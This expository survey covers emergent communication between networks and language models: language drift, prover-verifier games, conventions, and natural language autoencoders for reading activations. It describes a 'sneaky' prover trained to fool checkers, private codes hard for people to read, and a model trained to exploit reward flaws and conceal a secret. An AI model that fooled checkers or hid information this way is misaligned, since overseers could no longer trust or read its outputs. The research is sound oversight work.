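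The method limits drift but does not remove the incentive for it. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle and returned to ordinary joint training, the English deteriorated sharply while the German kept improving. Rare words drifted even while the method was in use.

Another option is to keep training on human examples throughout the game. With enough weight on those examples, the English stayed up to 1.2 points better than with seeded iterated learning, but the German was 0.9 to 3.6 points worse. Lu, Singhal and colleagues later combined the two methods in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), because training on human examples could collapse late and seeded iterated learning left models worse at predicting human text.

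These scores measure similarity to reference texts, not whether people understand the messages. Lazaridou and colleagues did test human receivers in the cartoon game, collecting 400 judgements for each sender. They tried one remedy that penalizes a sender more as its word probabilities move away from those of the original language model, a method also used to train natural language autoencoders. In another, they froze the captioning model, drew 20 captions from it for each picture, and trained the sender only to choose among them. They tried two ways of scoring the captions.

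| Sender | Success with trained receiver | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| No human language | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model, no task reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captioning model, task reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captioning model, task reward and penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Choice among captions, first scoring method | 92% | 81% |
| Choice among captions, second scoring method | 83% | 86% |

The penalty recovered less than half of what people had lost, so they would have done better with the original captioning model. Choosing among that model's captions was the only approach that made the reward useful to people, and only the second scoring method gave a statistically significant gain over the original model. Choosing works because the sender can't alter the captions, but it depends on the captioning model producing a suitable one.

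### Receivers that keep their own meanings

All the receivers in that table except the people had adjusted to the sender during training. A frozen receiver can't adjust, so if it learned from human text that "punk" does not mean "child", a sender that uses the word that way will lose rounds until it stops.

Lazaridou and colleagues tested this with a receiver that was trained on human captions and then frozen. People's success rose from 69 to 75 per cent with the sender that had the penalty, and from 81 to 86 per cent with the sender that used the first scoring method. It hardly changed with the second scoring method, and fell from 71 to 68 per cent with a sender trained on captioning alongside the game. That last sender succeeded 80 per cent of the time with the frozen receiver, so it may have learned quirks of the receiver that people do not share.

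*Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023) reports a clearer benefit for people. The researchers took a captioning model trained to imitate human captions and tuned its language components so that its captions helped an off-the-shelf retrieval model find the right image. The tuning required images but no new captions. When people picked the target image from among distractors, the tuned model's captions helped them more than captions written by humans. The tuned captions also used plain description in place of some of the more abstract language in human captions.

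Human captions usually describe an image by itself, so this result does not mean that the model was better than people at the same task. In Lazaridou and colleagues' game, when human senders chose a caption at random, their human partners picked the target 81 per cent of the time on the harder pairs. This rose to 97 per cent when the senders could see the distractor and choose a caption accordingly. Each figure comes from only 50 rounds.

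### Writing for a weaker checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a large language model's written solutions to school mathematics problems. When they rewarded the model only for correct answers, its solutions became longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *prover verifier games improve legibility*, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

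The alternative was a game between this model, the prover, and a smaller model, the verifier. Each round had three steps:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. They trained the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for incorrect solutions that did so.
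3. They added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and restarted both models from their original weights.

Kirchner and colleagues call a prover legible to a verifier if the verifier accepts its correct solutions and rejects the incorrect ones that a sneaky prover of the same kind can produce. They tested whether this legibility also made solutions easier for people to check. In the main study, 75 people made nearly 16,000 judgements, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution.

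Over the rounds of training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, they judged these as well as they had judged the original model's solutions, but no better, even though the trained prover solved substantially more problems. It still solved fewer than the prover rewarded only for correctness, and researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

People also became worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors. That result comes from a pilot study in which ten people judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

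The result of training depended on the verifier's size. Training worked when the verifier's pretraining had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size, but they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

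A weaker verifier may help people because it can't fill in missing steps, so the prover has to write them out. The verifier learns during the game, but it learns to judge correctness against known answers, and restarting both models limits their chance to develop private conventions. The sneaky role also penalises a verifier that relies on style. When the researchers dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for being convincing, human accuracy did not improve significantly, though this result comes from the same flawed pilot.

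A legible solution lets a reader check the answer, but it need not show how the model found it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes training one model only for correctness and a second to rewrite its solutions so they are easy to check. This could reduce the legibility tax, but readers would see a translation of the first model's solution, and that solution may itself be an incomplete account of the model's reasoning.

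### Codes that language models build together

More recent studies suggest that a frozen receiver protects only the parts of language that it needs. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, trained a small language model to summarise a passage for a frozen model, which then had to answer a question about it. The sender's score was

(1 − λ) × answer quality − λ × (summary length / passage length)

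where λ sets how much brevity matters. With no length penalty, the summaries grew longer and closer to the original passage. With a strong penalty, they became telegraphic and lost function words, such as "the" and "of". This fits an earlier test by Stöpler and colleagues, in which removing such words from the passages only slightly reduced the quality of the receiver's answers.

Another version of the training penalised summaries to which the receiver assigned low probability, instead of long ones. This largely prevented the telegraphic style, since a string of content words is short but improbable. Neither version improved the sender's grammar, but training lasted only 240 steps.

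Short messages can be readable if the reader knows their history. People who repeatedly discuss the same objects tend to shorten their names for them. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that off-the-shelf language models do this poorly. After further training, their messages became shorter and more stable over a game, and their accuracy improved. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) also uses repeated games, where both models have a record of every earlier message, target and guess. A person with the same record could trace a short name back to a fuller description, but someone who saw only the final message might not understand it. *GlossoGen* (2026) cites work by Vaduguru and colleagues (2026) on conventions that people can understand.

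Limiting a sender to familiar words does not guarantee that those words keep their usual meanings. In *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025), networks first learn a set of colour names and then play a game in which the sender can use only those names. Playing the game can still move the boundary between, say, "blue" and "green".

When language models develop a code by revising written instructions, those instructions can become a readable record of the code. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, two models from different providers exchanged messages through a restricted channel, and in successful runs their optimised prompts came to contain the code in plain text. The models could still communicate without their memory of earlier rounds, so the written rules were enough. The codes also worked for objects that had not appeared during the game.

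In one game, the successful code gave each attribute its own position. In a harder game, the whole message stood for a single number. Suppose, for example, that there are three colours and three shapes, each numbered from 0 to 2, and an object's number is 3 × colour + shape. The sender writes this number in four-digit binary, using "a" for 0 and "b" for 1. Colour 1 with shape 0 is number 3, or "aabb", while colour 1 with shape 1 is number 4, or "abaa". Changing only the shape alters three of the four letters, and no letter stands for a colour or a shape. The messages would be hard to decipher without the rule, but anyone who reads it in the prompt can work out the message for every object.

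## Putting a model's activations into words

Most models that start with English produce messages that people can at least read, but the activations behind those messages are still lists of numbers. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are meant to put those numbers into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method and applied it to Claude, Anthropic's family of language models.

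Training an NLA is a reconstruction game. The sender, called the activation verbalizer, describes an activation in English text, and the receiver, called the activation reconstructor, tries to reconstruct the activation from that text.

### How the game works

A third model, the target, supplies the activations, and its weights never change. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. The researchers choose one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through, and record the target's activation at a single token. This activation depends on that token and the text before it.

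The sender starts as a full copy of the target. Its prompt is a request to describe a vector, with a placeholder that the program replaces with the activation. The sender then writes a description of four or five short passages. The receiver is a copy of the target without the layers above the chosen one. It processes the description, and a learned formula converts the receiver's activation at the last token into a guess at the original activation.

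Training tries to minimise the average squared error

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the description and R(z) is the receiver's guess. The program scales activations to length 1, so only their direction matters. The error is 0 if the guess points the same way as the original, 2 if the two are at right angles, and 4 if they point in opposite directions. The usual way to report the result is the fraction of variance explained:

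FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. For example, if guessing h̄ every time gave an error of 0.5, an FVE of 0.7 would mean that the receiver's error was 0.15.

The receiver learns by ordinary gradient descent. The sender's words are discrete, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

r(h, z) = −‖h − R(z)‖²

In the versions for open models, the sender writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that led to better guesses more likely.

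Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this objective doesn't require a description to be readable or related to the activation's content. A sender could swap the words "dog" and "recipe" in every description, and a receiver that swapped them back would do just as well, as with the relabelled codes in the four-object game. Two other parts of the training keep the descriptions close to ordinary English.

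The initial training is needed because a fresh copy of the target has never received a middle-layer activation as input and produces nonsense when it gets one. The researchers gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, many snippets of text that broke off at random points and asked it which features a language model would use to predict what came next. One snippet, about arrests at the Korean court in 1519, ended mid-title at "Annals of the Jos". Opus wrote in its summary that the next words had to complete the dynasty's name and that the text was a formal historical chronicle. The sender learned to produce such summaries from the activations at the ends of the snippets, and the receiver learned to produce the activations from the summaries.

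The descriptions therefore start as one model's guesses about what another might be computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and must introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

The other safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the style of these summaries. In outline, the sender maximises

E[r(h, z)] − β D(S‖S₀)

where S stands for the sender's current probabilities for each next token, S₀ for its probabilities after the initial training, D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and β for the weight of the penalty. A similar penalty only partly prevented language drift in Lazaridou and colleagues' cartoon game.

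The initial training seems to matter a lot. In some early runs without it, the sender's output degenerated into garbled text while FVE kept rising, so the receiver was making good use of messages that no person could read.

*Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes a very similar method that Slava Chalnev developed independently. He used the open model Qwen3-8B and initially trained it to answer questions about activations and predict nearby words, instead of training it on summaries. In 95.7 per cent of cases, the receiver's guess was closer to the correct activation than to any other in a pool of 1,000. But details in the descriptions were often wrong. For a text in which Alice gave apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles.

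Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes, which had direct access to the activations and did better in all six classification tasks. When classifying text as positive or negative, for example, the probes scored 88.5 per cent and a judge using the descriptions scored 72.5 per cent. He warns that the training rewards text for putting the receiver in a state like the original one, not for explaining the activation.

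### What the descriptions gain from training

In the Anthropic experiments, FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also devised five tests in which they could predict what an activation should contain. In one, the target processed about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked. The mark was either always beside the right answer or always beside a wrong one, and the researchers checked whether the descriptions showed which.

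Scores on all five tests rose during training for autoencoders built on three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83 to 86 per cent on a classification test for the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder. The higher scores show that the descriptions carry more information as training goes on. But a language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the scores don't show that anyone needs the descriptions to get that information.

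The researchers also checked whether the sender and receiver had developed a private code. They shuffled the passages in each description, paraphrased them, and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drops did not grow during training. Denamganaï found a similar result with a released autoencoder, where rewording a description did only 2.1 per cent as much harm as replacing it with the description of another activation.

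These results are evidence against a code that depends on punctuation or on the choice between synonyms, but they don't rule out a code that relies on false statements in ordinary language. If the sender always wrote about dogs when the original text was about recipes, the French translation would be about dogs too, and a receiver that had learned the pattern would rebuild the activation as well as it did before the translation.

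Analogies provide better evidence that the descriptions follow some of the structure in the activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested four released autoencoders on analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and had the sender describe the result. When they took the activations at the words themselves, 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions contained the fourth word of the analogy, and hardly any contained the subtracted word. The rate was still 77 to 82 per cent for analogies in which the third word alone never led to the fourth. This is fairly impressive because the sender had never trained on sums or differences of activations, but it only shows that one word in the description is right.

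Descriptions can also contain information that the target model fails to report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language, or the period of a book. They gave it either the text or descriptions of its own activations while processing the text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording of the questions. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text did contain the clues, but Qwen could not use them when asked directly.

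Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI agent a harder task, which was to interview a model and find its hidden motive. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that agents with an autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the model's training data, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents without one, even with other tools. The autoencoder gave agents a real advantage, but they still failed in most runs, and a language model rather than a person read the autoencoder's output.

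### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

A description could be informative without corresponding to anything that affects the target's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by editing a description and feeding the change back into the target. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line that ends in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned rabbits several times, which suggests that the model had chosen its rhyme before it wrote the second line. The test had four steps:

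1. Replace "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, and change related words to match, such as "carrot" to "cheese".
2. Have the receiver convert both the original and the edited description into activations.
3. Subtract the first of these activations from the second. The result, Δ, is the direction of the change.
4. Add this direction to the target's real activation at the line break, and let the target finish the couplet.

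The last step replaces the activation h with

h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common rhymes were "mouse" and "house". But the method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". A more direct approach, replacing the whole activation with the receiver's version of the edited description, had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work on Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

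The edit is good evidence that the word "rabbit" in the description refers to something in the activation that influences the rhyme. It does not support everything else in the description, which included invented quotations such as "Wearing my white jacket".

Adding a "mouse" direction might also just make the model more likely to write about mice, whether or not it had a plan. The researchers addressed this possibility with a second edit. The prompt asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction indicated a reward for even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common, even though the edit added no mention of odd numbers. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt.

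### False details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often contain false statements about the text, and that the rate of these errors stayed roughly flat during training. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the autoencoder correctly identified the subject but named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

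The writing got steadily worse, which is not surprising, since the sender gets no reward for writing well. Part of the decline may be due to the logarithm applied to the sender's reward. Informal experiments without it produced noticeably better writing at the same FVE.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected reconstruction to discourage false claims. They found that deleting a true claim from a description worsened the receiver's guess more than deleting a false one. But the difference was noisy, and false claims related to the text helped the receiver more than unrelated false claims.

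*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from a text about a singer whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. These names are wrong, but two of the surnames end much like Grizzell, so they might well have helped the receiver.

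Lek and colleagues used a language model to check claims in the output of the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims had no support in the source text. This measure is strict, because it counts even a reasonable guess as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it.

They then trained new autoencoders for three open models. As FVE rose, so did the proportion of unsupported claims and the number of writing faults, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had reported a flat error rate. The correlations between FVE and an index of these two problems ranged from 0.78 to 0.96. These correlations are not conclusive, because any two things that increase steadily during training will be correlated.

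The same descriptions were also becoming more informative. They got better for distinguishing between very similar texts that give different answers to the same question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A description can therefore contain more information about the text and also more errors.

### Starting from false descriptions

The most serious challenge to the method came in summer 2026 from an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that used Anthropic's released code. The researchers trained one autoencoder normally. For another, they told Claude to identify the important features of each text and then write related nonsense instead. For example, Claude's summary of an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art placed the origin of the art in Portuguese fishing villages. The rest of the training was identical.

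Afterwards, both described activations from 1,000 new texts, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each claim was plausible, meaning true of the text.

| Summaries in the initial training | FVE after initial training | Final FVE | Plausible claims after initial training | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

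The autoencoder that started with false summaries almost caught up with the normal one in reconstruction, but more than 99 per cent of its claims remained implausible. The normal one lost nearly two-thirds of its plausible claims as its FVE improved, which agrees with the trend Lek and colleagues found. Someone with only the FVE scores could not have told which autoencoder had started with false summaries.

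One likely explanation is that the receiver relies mostly on a small amount of accurate text. Even when Claude wrote nonsense, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. Another autoencoder, trained only on the final passage of each normal summary, still reached an FVE of 0.67. Similarly, in Bazzani and Mossing's work with Qwen3-8B, a receiver reached 0.64 when given only the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description. The false claims may also vary with the text in a regular way that the receiver can learn, as in the example of dogs and recipes.

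The experiment has important limits. It used one small and fairly old model, and 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 in Anthropic's standard setup. A language model did all the judging. The normal autoencoder was much less accurate than Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6, whose claims were plausible 64 per cent of the time for themes, 28 per cent for named things and 24 per cent for details. The Opus autoencoder had a lower FVE, at 0.61, so higher reconstruction scores don't imply more accurate descriptions. However, descriptions might stay more accurate with larger models.

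In a milder version of the test, the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, and training removed it within about an eighth of the run. Descriptions have a limited length, and a sentence that never changes takes up space without giving the receiver any information. Training therefore seems to remove text that is useless to the receiver, but false text can survive if it is useful.

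Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already conceded that reconstruction doesn't guarantee truth and that the summaries could introduce biases. They had also found that true claims helped the receiver more than false ones, and that errors did not become more common in their own runs. But their autoencoders started with honest summaries, so this evidence does not show that training could correct summaries that were false at the start. Since nobody would use false summaries on purpose, the fall from 21 to 7.6 per cent in the normal autoencoder is more worrying in practice. That result needs to be replicated on larger models.

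### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Even a description with no false details about the text could be wrong about what the target was doing. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the right activation. They imagine a description with two parts: the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news.

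If the receiver needs only the first part to rebuild the activation, removing the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not change the score. If the second part does affect the receiver's guess, the sender is rewarded for moving the guess closer to the activation, whether or not what the second part says is true.

Denamganaï's experiments show a similar gap for facts about the text. A person who relies on a description needs to tell a true account from a false one, but the sender and receiver are not trained to do this because their training involves no competing descriptions. The receiver favoured the right description in all 320 comparisons when the alternatives described activations from other conversations, but it did little better than chance when the alternative was the same description with one false claim.

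Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could point to their deletion test, in which true claims mattered more than false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that the test covered only claims about the text, not about the model's reasoning. They add that the receiver used related false claims more than unrelated ones, as we would expect if the reward depends on closeness instead of truth.

More importantly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat good reconstruction as proof that a description is accurate. They recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and checking any hypothesis by other means. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began to write in it, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. Even if some details were wrong, the descriptions led the researchers to faulty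 training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

Šekrst and Geld accept this way of working, but object that it fails where people most want to use the method. If a model has a hidden goal, there may be no other way to confirm a description of it. Their main example is whether a model believes it is being tested. Anthropic reports that descriptions indicated such a belief on 26 per cent of the problems in a popular coding test, and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The rate tended to fall when researchers made the tests more realistic, and rose or fell as expected when they adjusted the model's activations.

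Šekrst and Geld argue that this shows only that something in the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. It could be a belief about being tested, or a response to artificial wording or the format of test questions. They also argue that the edit from "reward" to "penalty" shows that the activation influences the choice of number, but not that it represents a belief about rewards.

This seems right about what the training guarantees, but it is not evidence that the descriptions are usually wrong about a model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that their measure moves in the expected direction, not that it gives the true rate.

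A more direct test is whether the descriptions help a reader predict what the model will do. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues (2026) that tested predictions of whether changing a prompt would change the model's behaviour. Several tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, gave no advantage over the transcript alone. This result is disappointing by the standard that a readable category should allow correct predictions about new cases.

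Šekrst and Geld suggest presenting the two parts of a description separately, so readers know which part the reconstruction score supports. To test an explanation, researchers could edit it and have the receiver rebuild the activation. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the score does not support the explanation. If it does change, they could apply the difference to the target, as in the rabbit test, and check whether the target behaves as the explanation predicts.

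### Changing the reward

Better training might reduce some of these problems. Bazzani and Mossing (Mossing also worked on the original paper) added a reward for accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the descriptions of each activation from 1 to 9 by comparing them with the text and several possible continuations. True and specific claims raised the score, and false ones lowered it.

Applying this reward throughout training reduced the sender's false claims, but apparently by making its descriptions vague. For example, one text was about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary autoencoder's description incorrectly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola. With the accuracy reward, the description mentioned an academic event at what was "likely" a university, which was safer but less useful.

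Bazzani and Mossing got better results by training normally for 500 steps and then adding the reward for only 50 more. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and most other scores held up. However, Opus 4.8 both gave the rewards and judged the final accuracy, so the sender may partly have learned what this judge accepts. The reward also ignored claims that the judge could not check, including those about the model's inner state, so it does not address Šekrst and Geld's objection.

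Longer training did not always help either. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved in the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions got worse at identifying a book's period and at naming a method that could have produced the target's answer to a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the sender replaced information useful to people with information more useful to the receiver. Other scores kept rising for most of the run, such as how often the descriptions revealed a secret word that the target had learned to conceal.

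Giving the sender more input can also lead it to copy the text. When Bazzani and Mossing gave it the activations for 12 tokens in a row, its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A quotation is easy to read but doesn't show how the model interpreted the passage.

Lek and colleagues identify another weakness in the reward. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and a description rules out up and down. This is useful information, but the average of right and left is still zero, so the receiver's best guess is no more accurate than before. The category "red square or blue circle" had the same problem in the reconstruction version of the four-object game. In general, the lowest error that the receiver can expect is

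2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that fit the description, so the sender gets no credit for information that leaves this average unchanged.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the receiver a noisy copy of the activation to denoise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, a description that rules out up now helps. Lek and colleagues report that Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness across three models, with fewer writing faults and less growth in unsupported claims. The new reward still doesn't check descriptions against the text, and they acknowledge that it may also favour unsupported wording.

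Denamganaï proposes a simpler change, training the sender and receiver to distinguish true descriptions from similar false ones. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes a description's score with the receiver trained alongside the sender from its score with an independent receiver. An independent receiver would not share a private code with the sender, but it could still give a high score to a false description that happened to contain the right quotation.

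### Passing activations through a list of concepts

Another approach limits what the reading model can access. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a system by Huang and colleagues that answers questions about an activation after passing it through a sparse concept bottleneck, a learned list of concepts of which only a few are active at a time. The answer has to come from those few concepts, so a person can check which ones were involved. In a natural language autoencoder, the sender has access to the whole activation, and nobody can tell which part of it led to a particular sentence. The sender might even have inferred the claim from other clues.

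Descriptions built from a list of concepts can only combine the concepts on that list, whereas a natural language autoencoder can put any combination of ideas into a sentence. Huang and colleagues' system also needs training questions with known answers, which are hard to obtain for the things people most want to know about a model.

Learned concepts do not come with names either. Sparse autoencoders use the same kind of list to rebuild activations, and a person or a language model usually labels each concept by examining the inputs that activate it most strongly. Šekrst and Geld note that a label can predict these inputs well and still describe something that only tends to occur alongside the real concept.

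Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared a sparse autoencoder with their own method in the search for Haiku 3.5's hidden motive. The sparse autoencoder contained concepts for some of the model's habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive that connected them. It did not reliably help the agents find the motive.

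## When the learner shares no common ground with people

A natural language autoencoder starts from models already trained on English text, so it inherits a great deal from the people who wrote that text. Networks that invent a code from scratch inherit much less, so a person trying to read the code cannot rely on most of what lets two people understand each other.

### What people bring to a conversation

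Clark and Brennan divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. One person presents a remark, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of understanding, such as a nod, a relevant answer or continued attention. If the evidence is missing or wrong, they repair the misunderstanding. For example, if someone asks for "the blue one" and the other person reaches for a blue circle, the first might say "no, the square".

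The repair is quick because the two already share so much. They see the same table and the same colours. They have similar needs, so each can guess why the other might want a blue square. Both have been through thousands of misunderstandings with other people. Each also assumes that the other has this background, so three words are enough.

The sender and receiver in a typical referential game have very little common ground. Their only evidence of understanding is the reward, which comes after the round ends, too late for the sender to try again.

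Networks can learn a simple kind of repair if the game allows it. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of agents on a task that required each to know the other's private state. At each of ten steps, an agent could send one of six symbols, for a small penalty, or stay silent. It also received an echo of its previous message, which the program replaced with a random symbol a quarter of the time. Wu and Xiao report that the agents learned to detect when the echo didn't match the message they had chosen, and to respond to the mismatch. This kind of repair can correct a message damaged in transit, but it doesn't give the sender the evidence that Clark and Brennan's second phase is meant to provide, which is whether the partner understood a message that arrived intact.

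Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, model how two people build common ground over repeated conversations. They start from experiments in which a speaker describes the same odd figures to the same listener many times. The first description might be "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand", but after three to six repetitions "martini" is enough. In one experiment, when a new listener took over after six rounds, speakers went back to long descriptions, then shortened them again. Misunderstandings were rare throughout, at about 2.3 per cent, so the speakers were good at judging what a stranger would need.

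In the standard model that Hawkins and colleagues build on, a speaker who wants to pick out object o tends to choose the utterance u with the highest value of

U(u; o) = (1 − w) log L₀(o | u) − w c(u)

Here c(u) is a penalty on the utterance u that grows with its length, and w sets how much the penalty matters. L₀(o | u) is the probability that an imagined listener would pick o after hearing u. The speaker relies on this imagined listener because it has no access to the real listener's mind.

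Hawkins and colleagues drop the standard model's assumption that both people give words the same fixed meanings. In their model, a speaker has a general expectation about what words mean in the community, and a separate one for each partner that changes with experience. With a stranger, the speaker starts from the general expectation, which explains why speakers return to long descriptions when they change partners. Meanings that work with several partners gradually become part of the general expectation.

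They also point out that most simulations of communicating populations, including those with neural networks, give each agent a single code to use with every partner. Such an agent can't adapt its messages to a person who is struggling to understand them, so the person has to do all the adapting.

### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described the reader's problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is studying a language with no known relatives. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after deciding which words of the language mean "the same". Quine argued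 that the linguist could always keep a different translation of "gavagai" by translating those words differently too.

Children face a similar problem when they learn words, and they solve it quickly. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, an online essay about how words could mean the same thing to different minds, estimates how many examples a child would need if a word could mean anything. Suppose a child's view of a scene contains a million bits, and a word could stand for any yes-or-no property of those bits. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) such properties. Each example of the word rules out at most half of those remaining, so the child would need about 2^1,000,000 examples, vastly more than the number of atoms in the known universe. Real children often need only a few examples, and sometimes just one, so they must be choosing from a far shorter list of possible meanings.

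Developmental psychologists have identified some of the tendencies that shorten the list of possible meanings. Young children tend to take a new word as the name of a whole object and to extend it to other objects of the same shape. Quine himself later argued that people share innate standards of similarity. An adult who teaches a child a word has the same tendencies, so the meaning that seems obvious to the child is usually the one the adult meant.

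A network may have a different list of categories. Suppose a person tries to teach it the word "square" in the four-object game by showing it a red square and saying "square", then showing it a red circle and saying "not square". Someone who thinks in terms of colour and shape could tell from these two examples what the word means. But if the network represents the objects only by colour and by the mixed split, which groups the red square with the blue circle, the first example rules out "blue", the second rules out "red", and the only category left is "red square or blue circle".

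The person and the network now each have a meaning that fits everything that has happened. The network can pick the right square when the person asks for a square and wants the red one. But if the person wants the blue one, they expect the listener to pick it with probability ½, while the network gives it probability 0.

One more example would expose this mistake but might not correct it. In a Bayesian model, a meaning that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Similarly, if the network has no category for shape, more examples of squares can show that its current guess is wrong, but it will need new categories to learn the right meaning.

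In Quine's example, no amount of pointing could show whether a speaker's word "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". A reader who translates it as "rabbit" will still predict correctly when the speaker will use it, so the ambiguity matters less if readability means prediction. The practical danger is that the reader's category and the learner's match on every case so far but differ on the next one, which is more likely when the learner's sense of similarity is unlike ours.

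### Networks that perceive differently

Researchers can't study a truly alien learner, but they can pair networks that process pictures in different ways. Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023), in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, used seven existing image-recognition networks with different designs and training. They froze the networks and added small trainable layers for sending and receiving messages. Each message was a list of 16 or 64 continuous numbers instead of symbols. The receiver chose among 64 photographs, so a random guess would be right 1.6 per cent of the time.

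| Test | Numbers per message | Same network on both sides | Two different networks | Community of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of object | 16 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 96.8% |
| Unfamiliar kinds of object | 16 | 90.5% | 62.9% | 72.2% |
| Familiar kinds of object | 64 | 98.6% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Unfamiliar kinds of object | 64 | 94.8% | 82.2% | 72.2% |
| Faces of celebrities | 64 | 98.1% | 48.1% | 38.3% |

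Pairs of different networks communicated almost as well as pairs of identical ones about the kinds of object they had trained on. They did much worse on unfamiliar material, especially faces, although results for faces varied greatly between pairs. Testing only on familiar kinds of object can therefore make a code seem more widely shared than it is.

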